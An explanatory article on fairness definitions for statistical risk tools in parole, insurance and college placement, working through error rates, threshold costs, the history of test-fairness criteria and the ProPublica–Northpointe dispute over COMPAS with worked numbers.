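# Fairness of automated decisions in criminal justice, insurance and education: which definitions conflict and who is harmed

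## What do these systems predict, and how can they be wrong?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that rest on statistical predictions treat groups of people justly. Courts, parole authorities, insurers, schools and colleges all make such decisions. A parole board may consult an estimate of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, an insurer bases a driver's premium on the claims it expects from that driver, and a college may send a new student to a remedial course because it expects the student to fail the regular one. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness for these predictions. Most compare protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic such as race or sex, and many compare how often the predictions are wrong for each group.

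The practice is older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley counted births and deaths in a small town to estimate life expectancy. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, such estimates were used to price annuities, investments that pay a sum every year until the holder dies. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess identified facts in prisoners' files that correlated with success or failure on parole, and used them to build a prediction tool. Fairness drew wide public attention much later, largely through a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use.

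### From records to a decision

Some automated decisions involve no prediction. For example, software that checks a welfare applicant's income against a limit applies a rule that officials wrote. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such software from systems that derive their own rule from past cases to forecast what a person will do. The fairness debate is mostly about these forecasting systems.

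Developers of a forecasting system start with records of people whose outcome they already know. Each record holds facts from before the decision, such as age and earlier convictions, and an outcome from after it, such as a new arrest. The recorded outcome is called the label. A statistical method finds the formula that best predicts the label from the earlier facts. For a new person, the formula gives a risk score, a number that estimates how likely that person is to have the outcome. *Classification* explains that an ideal score would work like a lookup table that gives, for every combination of facts, the share of people with those facts who had the outcome. Real tools only approximate that table because there are far more possible combinations than cases on file.

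The institution then chooses a threshold score, treats anyone at or above it as high risk, and attaches a consequence. In parole, the label is usually a new arrest or conviction after release, and a prisoner who reaches the threshold may stay in prison. In car insurance, the label is the cost of past claims, and the predicted cost goes straight into the premium. In course placement, the label is how earlier students did in a college-level course, and a student whose predicted chance of failing is too high takes a remedial course first. At least 71 percent of US colleges use a placement test, according to Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*. They built an alternative that places students by predicted performance and tried it on 12,544 first-year students at seven community colleges in New York State.

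The label is rarely the exact thing an institution cares about. Wang and colleagues found that colleges using Navigate, a tool for finding students at risk of dropping out, choose different labels. Some predict enrolment until the next fall, others graduation within four years, and others graduation at any time. A student who leaves for a year and returns to finish counts as a dropout if the label is enrolment, but as a success if it is graduation at any time. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), a research study for the UK Ministry of Justice, counted only guilty convictions, so an unreported assault was recorded as no assault. If police and courts record one group's conduct more fully than another's, the scores will reflect that difference.

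### Points tables, and who has the last word

Most of the tools now in use are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Many US judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and a clerk could fill it in with a pencil. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) covers three outcomes. For one of them, a new arrest before trial, the table works like this:

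| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at the current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one recent missed court date gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which the tool converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The same person at 23 would get 5 points and a score of 4.

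The points come from logistic regression, a standard method that weights each fact and turns the weighted sum into a probability. One of the PSA's researchers, quoted in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), said the team simplified the regression weights to make scoring easier.

Logistic regression has also been the predominant model in violence prediction, according to a survey by Setchi and colleagues, and many established tools are unweighted checklists. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use predictors whose criminal-history items require only counting that a person can do in their head. Most predictive models in personal car and home insurance are generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, according to a 2020 white paper by US state insurance regulators that their association, NAIC (2025), reprints in its *Model Review Manual*. Police in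 Durham, England, used a more complex model from 2016 to 2021, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, over a range of tasks, well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning.

Whether to call such tools "AI" is partly a matter of preference. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) classes OASys, the assessment system of the prison and probation service in England and Wales, as an actuarial framework and not as AI. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, describes the same system as machine learning. Either term can describe a regression fitted to past cases, and the choice of term doesn't change how the errors work. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025. The Ministry of Justice scheduled a successor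 for 2026 that also draws on actuarial reoffending data.

It matters more whether a score advises or decides. The organisation behind the PSA, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, states in *How the PSA Works* that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion", and the UK Ministry of Justice says its scores are "never the sole determinant" of a decision. In Louisiana, by contrast, a 2024 law allows prisoners a parole hearing only if a scoring tool named TIGER rates them low risk. ProPublica and Verite News reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically. But a score can decide cases in practice even when it is officially advisory. Some members of the Louisiana board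 refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high rating before the law required it.

### The four cells

Suppose a parole authority uses a tool to score 1,000 people from group A, releases all of them and waits to see who reoffends. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The tool flags 500 people as high risk, and 300 of them reoffend. In total, 500 of the 1,000 reoffend. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the tool flagged them and whether they reoffended.

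| Group A | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 200 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 300 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the tool predicts the outcome, as in a medical test. Four figures can be calculated from the table, each based on a different group of people.

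| Measure | Among whom | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffend | everyone in the group | 500 / 1,000 | 50 percent |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged | those who do not reoffend | 200 / 500 | 40 percent |
| False negative rate: share wrongly not flagged | those who reoffend | 200 / 500 | 40 percent |
| Positive predictive value: share who reoffend | those flagged | 300 / 500 | 60 percent |

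For a flagged prisoner and the board member reading the file, the useful figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is 60 percent. A prisoner who would not reoffend is more concerned with the false positive rate, the chance of being flagged anyway, which is 40 percent. For a possible victim, the danger comes from reoffenders the tool does not flag. They number 200 of the 500 who reoffend, a false negative rate of 40 percent.

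The false positive rate is different from the share of flags that turn out wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Both are 40 percent in group A, but only because the number of people the tool flags equals the number who do not reoffend. If the authority raises the threshold so that the tool flags 300 people, of whom 210 reoffend, then 90 of the 300 flags are wrong, or 30 percent, while the false positive rate is 90 out of 500, or 18 percent. The false negative rate rises to 290 out of 500, or 58 percent. Without changing any scores, the authority has spared 110 people a wrong flag and missed 90 more people who reoffend.

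Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The original tool is right about 600 of the 1,000 people in group A, which sounds poor, but a useless tool can have high accuracy. In the Ministry of Justice's study of serious violence, 4.2 percent of the people followed had the outcome over nine years. A tool that never flagged anyone would have been correct for the other 95.8 percent, but would have missed everyone who had the outcome.

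Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports values of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in US federal prisons. Ignoring ties, the person without the outcome scores higher in 21 to 25 percent of such pairs.

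None of these figures shows in advance which people will fall into each cell. A tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without being able to pick out the 40, experts told ProPublica. Alonzo Allen had a moderate TIGER rating when the Louisiana board paroled him in 2021, and nearly four years later he was driving trucks full time and had not violated his parole. He would count as a false positive in a table like the one above. His success does not prove that his score was miscalculated, since most people with a 40 percent risk do not reoffend. His outcome is known only because the board released him, and under the 2024 law he would have had no hearing.

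The decision determines whose outcome is recorded, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Colleges face it too, because they cannot observe how a student would have done in a course the student was not allowed to take. Bergman and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the prediction error for college English but made almost no difference for mathematics, so its size has to be checked in each case.

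### What an error costs

The four cells count errors without weighing them. Weighing is what the threshold does, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be a person's risk, let *F* be the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a false negative (a miss). Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

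*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If keeping a harmless person in prison is three times as bad as missing someone who reoffends, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If a false positive only leads to an unneeded offer of counselling, and a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Statistical methods can't determine how bad each error is. Somebody has to decide how many months of one person's liberty are worth a given reduction in the risk to others, and most institutions never write that figure down.

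The same score can therefore be reasonable in one use and hard to defend in another. TIGER began as a way to assign help. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training. A false positive then meant that someone sat through a class he did not need. A false negative was worse, because someone who needed help went without it. Since 2024, a false positive can cause someone to lose the chance of parole and spend years longer in prison. Dancy's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Australian Corrective Services* describes how parts of Australia use one tool, the LSI-R, to inform prison placement, therapeutic programmes and parole, so a single wrong score can harm someone in several ways. In education, a wrong flag from a dropout tool may bring a student an unnecessary offer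 of support, whereas a wrong remedial placement means paying tuition for a course that earns no credit toward a degree.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concludes from cases where context matters this much that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". That seems too strong where a score alone decides, as in Louisiana, because a false positive means a cancelled hearing. The claim is more persuasive where a judge or probation officer can set the score aside, because the error rates of the decisions can then differ from those of the tool.

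Insurance premiums do not fit the four cells, because a premium is an amount of money rather than a decision to flag or clear someone. Insurers' models predict how often a customer will claim, how much each claim will cost, or the "pure premium", which is the expected cost of claims before expenses and profit. Suppose a model predicts five claims a year from every 100 drivers of a certain kind, at an average of $6,000. The pure premium is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 per driver. If 1,000 such drivers cost the insurer $240,000, or $240 each, it has overcharged them by $60 each. If they cost $360,000, it has undercharged them by $60 each, and other customers or the shareholders cover the difference.

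An error in a single driver's premium can't be seen, because most drivers make no claim in a given year and so pay more than they get back, which is how insurance is meant to work. Over- and undercharging show up only in averages over many people, and the result depends heavily on which people are included. The four cells apply again when an insurer decides whether to offer a policy at all. Velogica, a life insurance tool, informs both that decision and the rate. Its developer advertises that humans underwrite fewer than 5 percent of applications.

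## What definitions of fairness have been proposed?

The invented parole tool described above flags 500 of the 1,000 people in group A, where 500 people reoffend. A second group, B, also has 1,000 people, but only 200 reoffend. Most definitions of fairness require some figure to be equal in the two groups, but they differ on which one. The definitions also go by many names, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". *Classification* mentions dozens of statistical criteria but reduces them to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency.

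In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Y* is the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not), *R* is the risk score and *D* is the decision (1 if the tool flags the person). The vertical bar can be read as "among", so Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share of group A that the tool flags.

### Leaving the characteristic out

The simplest proposal is to keep race or sex out of the formula, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. If *X* stands for all the other facts in a person's file, the score has to depend on *X* alone:

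*R* = *f*(*X*)

Unawareness requires that a decision not use a protected attribute such as race, so it addresses the complaint "you held my race against me". The PSA's points table for new arrests meets this requirement for race but not for age, which counts towards the score.

Withholding a protected characteristic from a model fails to make it fair when the permitted facts include proxies, which carry information about the characteristic. A lender that never asks about race can still refuse loans in particular neighbourhoods because most people there are Black, a practice known as redlining. *Classification* gives the less obvious example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly more common among women in the United States. One such fact is almost no help in identifying a person's sex, but the hundreds in a browsing history can together identify it with high accuracy. A model without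 access to the characteristic then infers it from the other data and gives much the same scores as before. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) adds that this can happen without the developers knowing.

The effect of leaving out the characteristic varies from case to case. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, trained models on student records with and without the characteristic and measured the distance between the predictions for the two groups. For US law students, taking out race and gender cut the distance from 1.03 to 0.47. For mathematics students at two Portuguese secondary schools, taking out gender left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.73 before and 0.74 after.

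Leaving the characteristic out can even create a disparity. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive, but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, for example, that a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that race. An insurer that looks only at colour will treat a member with an aggressiveness of 2 like a non-member with a 3, and overcharge the member. An insurer that also records race can subtract the 1 and charge for aggressiveness alone.

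### Comparing groups

Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, means that the tool flags the same share of every group:

Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

Under demographic parity, a tool that flags 500 people in group A must also flag 500 in an equally large group B, even though only 200 people there reoffend. This criterion addresses the complaint that "they flag more of us than of them". If the tool gives scores instead of flags, the scores must have the same distribution in both groups.

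The formula for independence does not contain *Y*, so an auditor can check it without knowing what anyone went on to do. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say that many legal and professional frameworks use independence for this reason. Exact equality is rare in real data, so auditors usually allow some difference between groups. Under the "80 percent rule", for example, one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80 percent of another's. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that such fixed cut-offs raise false alarms in small groups, where chance alone produces large gaps, and miss real disparities in large groups.

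A prisoner in group B might accept that the groups have different shares of flags, given that they reoffend at different rates, and still object to how the mistakes fall. Separation addresses that objection. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it equalized odds and define it as

Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

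The formula requires two error rates to be equal across groups: the false positive rate, for people who do not reoffend (*y* = 0), and the false negative rate, for people who do (*y* = 1). Both rates are 40 percent in group A, so in group B the tool would have to flag 320 of the 800 people who do not reoffend and miss 80 of the 200 who do. If the false positive rates differ, someone in the group with the higher rate can complain, "I was never going to reoffend, and people like me are wrongly flagged more often." A perfect predictor would always satisfy separation, but it would violate independence whenever the base rates differed.

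Hardt and colleagues also propose a one-sided form, equal opportunity, which protects only people with the good outcome. Their example is a loan. Among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group must get the loan, and the criterion sets no condition for applicants who would default. If *Y* = 1 means repaying and *D* = 1 means getting the loan, the formula is

Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

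In a parole tool, *Y* = 1 is the bad outcome and *D* = 1 the bad decision, the reverse of the loan coding. The people with a claim to protection are those who would not reoffend, so the same idea requires equal false positive rates, with *Y* = 0 in the formula. Applying the loan formula unchanged to a parole audit would instead check whether the tool catches reoffenders equally often in both groups. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

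Separation starts from what people did and compares the scores they had. Sufficiency starts from the score and compares what people did:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = B), for every score *r*

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. If 60 of every 100 people in group A with a score of 7 reoffend, then 60 of every 100 people in group B with a score of 7 must reoffend too. Without sufficiency, a judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret a 7, and defendants in one group could object that a 7 overstates their risk.

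Calibration is stricter, since the score also has to be a true percentage in each group:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r*, for every score *r* and every group *g*

Suppose that, in both groups, 20 percent of the people with a score of "30 percent" reoffend. The tool satisfies sufficiency at that score but not calibration, and the developer can fix this by relabelling the 30 as a 20. Sufficiency and calibration are so close that *Classification* treats them as essentially equivalent.

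Developers often get sufficiency without trying. The same chapter describes an off-the-shelf model that predicted income from census records in California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, though nobody had designed it for that. This generally happens only if the model can tell the groups apart, either directly or through the same proxies that defeat unawareness.

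Predictive parity applies the same idea to the flag instead of the score, and makes the positive predictive values equal:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B)

Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. If 60 percent of the people a tool flags in group A reoffend, then 120 of 200 people flagged in group B must reoffend too. If the share is lower in one group, its members can complain that a flag on one of them is more often wrong.

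A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent. If everyone above it in group A has a risk of 60 percent, while in group B half of those above it have a risk of 60 percent and half a risk of 80 percent, the positive predictive values are 60 and 70 percent, even though every score is accurate. By contrast, if a score satisfies independence or separation, any decision made by applying the same threshold to everyone satisfies it too.

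### Comparing individuals

All of these group criteria concern averages, and an institution can match an average while treating people badly. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that, under audit, interviewed enough minority candidates but took less care to invite the strongest ones. Their alternative, individual fairness, is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that person *x* gets the favourable decision, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two people, from 0 (alike in everything relevant to the task) to 1. For every pair of people,

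|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. If two prisoners are 0.1 apart on a measure of how much they differ in relevant ways, their chances of release may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Under this definition, a prisoner who is denied parole can complain that someone just like them got it.

An ordinary threshold violates the rule that similar people be treated similarly, because two almost identical prisoners on either side of it have release probabilities of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues' scheme therefore makes decisions partly by chance, with the probability changing gradually from one person to the next. A parole board is unlikely to announce that it decides releases this way.

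The rule also depends entirely on the measure of distance. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, want it to be public and open to revision, and concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two job applicants who each have one year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. An employer would have to put a number on the difference between them, and between every other pair of applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs, though no sample can guarantee that the rule holds for every pair. If the measure places two groups far apart, the rule permits treating them very differently.

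Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in an imagined world. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write *D*(B) for the decision that a person would have received as a member of group B. For a person in group A with the facts *x*, the condition is

Pr(*D*(A) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = Pr(*D*(B) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

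Both sides concern the same person, so only the imagined group differs. The complaint is "I would have got parole if I were white".

Checking the condition takes three steps, illustrated here with the red cars. The first is to infer what the records do not show. A member of the red-loving race whose taste for red is 3 must have an aggressiveness of 2. The second is to change the person's race and recalculate everything that race affects, which lowers the taste for red to 2. The third is to recalculate the premium. The insurer that looks only at colour would now charge less, so its premium was unfair. The insurer that subtracts the effect of race would charge the same.

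Summaries often omit the second step. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a loan decision that stays the same when the applicant's race changes and "all other attributes remain constant". On that reading, any formula that omits race would pass, including the colour-only insurer's, so the criterion would add nothing to unawareness. Under the original definition, whatever race causes has to change along with race.

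An analyst therefore has to assume what race causes, and no data can fully settle whether the assumption is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind such a causal model are in general impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that an analyst must first choose which imagined worlds to compare, for example by deciding whether the same prisoner, born white, would have grown up in the same street and gone to the same school.

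*Counterfactual Fairness* used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades. Its model assumed that each student had an unobserved level of "knowledge", which affected college grades, admission test scores and first-year grades. That knowledge did not depend on race or sex was also an assumption of the model rather than a finding. Predictions based on knowledge alone were modestly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929, against 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.

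If predictions depend only on a quantity that has the same distribution in every group, the predictions will also have the same distribution in every group, which is independence again. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are equivalent for practical purposes. A 2024 reply is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Kusner and colleagues had already given one reason to distinguish the two criteria: a system can satisfy a rule about averages while strongly favouring half of a group because of its race and strongly disfavouring the other half. That seems right by definition, but an auditor who cannot verify the causal model has little evidence besides the group averages.

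### The same debate in the 1970s

Most of these criteria are older than the machine learning papers that made them famous. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money, and people soon asked whether hiring and admissions tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success in a job unequal chances of being hired. His definition is an early form of individual fairness.

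T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published a definition of fairness for groups in 1966 and 1968. It uses a single regression line for all groups to predict college grades from test scores. Cleary called a test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too low for its members, and biased in their favour if the predictions were too high. The nearest modern criterion is sufficiency, since an unbiased test score goes with the same expected grade in every group. Cleary found little evidence of such bias in the SAT, the main US admission test, at three colleges. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which is a bias in their favour by Cleary's definition, unless the grades were themselves biased.

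Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a common line could still produce different error rates when the groups had different base rates. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. The parole tool flags 500 people in group A, where 500 reoffend, so by this definition it should flag 200 in group B, where 200 reoffend. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern counterpart to this definition.

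In the same year Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form, as rules for how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. The answer depends on two other correlations: *a*, between group and later success, and *t*, between test and later success. With *a* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.5, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Permitted correlation between group and score | With *a* = 0.2, *t* = 0.5 | Nearest modern criterion |
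|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | *a* / *t* | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | *a* | 0.2 | None |
| No direct effect of group on score | *a* × *t* | 0.1 | Separation |
| No correlation at all | 0 | 0 | Independence |

The matches in the last column are exact only if the variables follow a normal distribution. Darlington proved that Cleary's rule and Thorndike's agree only when the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in success. Awkwardly, Cleary's rule allows a test's scores to correlate more strongly with race the worse the test predicts. Thorndike's rule lies between Cleary's and the separation rule, but Darlington doubted that this would help, because "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

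Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that, among people who would succeed, the same share of each group should be selected. Hardt and colleagues presented this definition as equal opportunity in 2016. Also in 1973, Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out two-sided versions of both definitions, which for a yes-or-no decision are equivalent to separation and sufficiency, respectively.

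The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject in March 1976, and according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on numerical definitions seems to have halted immediately afterwards. Researchers had several conflicting definitions and no technical way to choose among them. Petersen and Novick thought that models based on group parity could end up sanctioning the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued each result and maximise the total value, much as the threshold formula weighs the two kinds of error. Linn agreed that the models contained hidden values that people needed to discuss openly.

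Test developers turned to the narrower question of whether people of equal ability from different groups do equally well on a given test item. This is separation applied to one item at a time, usually with the total test score as a proxy for ability. In 1981, the US Employment Service adopted a form of independence without public debate, ranking each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991. In 2001, Cole wrote that about thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

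In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) regard the debate as unresolved and prove that adding criteria will not end it. If the data for two groups differ in any way, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list will still violate some criterion not on the list. An institution therefore has to decide whose complaint it most needs to answer. The table shows what each criterion would offer.

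| Criterion | What must be equal | Among whom | Who might ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The formula, which cannot use the characteristic | Everyone | A defendant who does not want race to count |
| Independence | Share with a flag, or the distribution of scores | All members of each group | A group that the tool flags more often |
| Separation | False positive and false negative rates | People with the same outcome | Campaigners who want to know which group bears the errors |
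| Equal opportunity | Chance of the favourable decision | People with the good outcome | A prisoner who would not reoffend |
| Sufficiency | Share who have the outcome | People with the same score | A judge who compares defendants by score |
| Calibration | Share who have the outcome, which must also match the score | People with the same score | An official who reads a score as a percentage |
| Predictive parity | Share who have the outcome | People with a flag | A parole board member who sees only the flag |
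| Individual fairness | Chance of the favourable decision, within the distance between two people | Every pair of people | An applicant who knows of a similar person who did better |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision, or its probability | One person, in the actual and the imagined group | Someone who suspects that race changed the result |

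## What was the COMPAS dispute about?

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells it, used the same records to argue that it was not biased. ProPublica compared error rates, which amounts to a test of separation, while Northpointe compared what happened to people with the same rating, a test of predictive parity.

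### What COMPAS is

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its developers started in the 1990s from the LSI-R, the tool that parts of Australia use. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as equivant. After an arrest, staff complete a 137-item questionnaire using the defendant's answers and criminal records. The items include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but not the defendant's race.

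Most COMPAS items have no effect on the risk scores. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the great majority are "needs factors", which are not used as predictors. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) summarises company documents that support this. The score for general reoffending uses 26 items about criminal record, drug use, work and education, plus the defendant's current age and age at first arrest.

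A formula combines these into a raw score, which the software converts to a decile score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a local population. Because a 7 is a rank and not a 70 percent chance of reoffending, an auditor can test the score for sufficiency but not for strict calibration. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica reported that the company does not publish the exact calculation.

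### ProPublica's study

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) began with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanors. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

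ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested thousands of cases, since two can't establish a pattern. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to court records through April 1, 2016. When they checked 400 random cases by hand, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

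ProPublica counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the score, which is the period the score is meant to cover according to Northpointe's own guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher as a flag, which included both "medium" and "high" scores. It justified this by citing a line in the guide that such scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies".

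The main analysis covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |
| Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 854 | 1,600 |

The base rates of new arrests were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.85 percent of the Black defendants and 23.45 percent of the white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 27.99 percent of the Black defendants and 47.72 percent of the white ones. Its errors therefore tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones.

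ProPublica made a second claim, which is often confused with the first. Using a logistic regression, the reporters compared defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same later behaviour, and found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The first claim was about who bears the errors, while the second, which later proved much weaker, suggested that something connected with race raises the score itself.

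### Northpointe divides by a different total

Northpointe replied with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They pointed out that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants were arrested again. They wrote that the difference in error rates was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

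The two sides took the same counts of mistakes and divided them by different totals.

| Mistake | Divided by | Black | White | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no new arrest | Everyone with no new arrest | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% | ProPublica |
| Flagged, no new arrest | Everyone flagged | 805 / 2,174 = 37% | 349 / 854 = 41% | Northpointe |
| Not flagged, new arrest | Everyone with a new arrest | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% | ProPublica |
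| Not flagged, new arrest | Everyone not flagged | 532 / 1,522 = 35% | 461 / 1,600 = 29% | Northpointe |

Both rows count the same 805 Black defendants. They make up 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37 percent of those who were flagged. Northpointe's method, which divides by the number flagged, also reverses the racial gap, with flags wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

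Northpointe defended its choice from the point of view of a judge, who knows a defendant's rating but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The company told ProPublica that the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". That is fair when a judge is interpreting one score, but it is a poor reason to ignore the error rates when evaluating the tool, because by then the outcomes are known and the 805 people have already had their bail hearings.

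ProPublica mixed up the two totals in its answer to the company, writing that 45 percent of the Black defendants with higher-risk scores were misclassified. The correct figure for that group is 37 percent.

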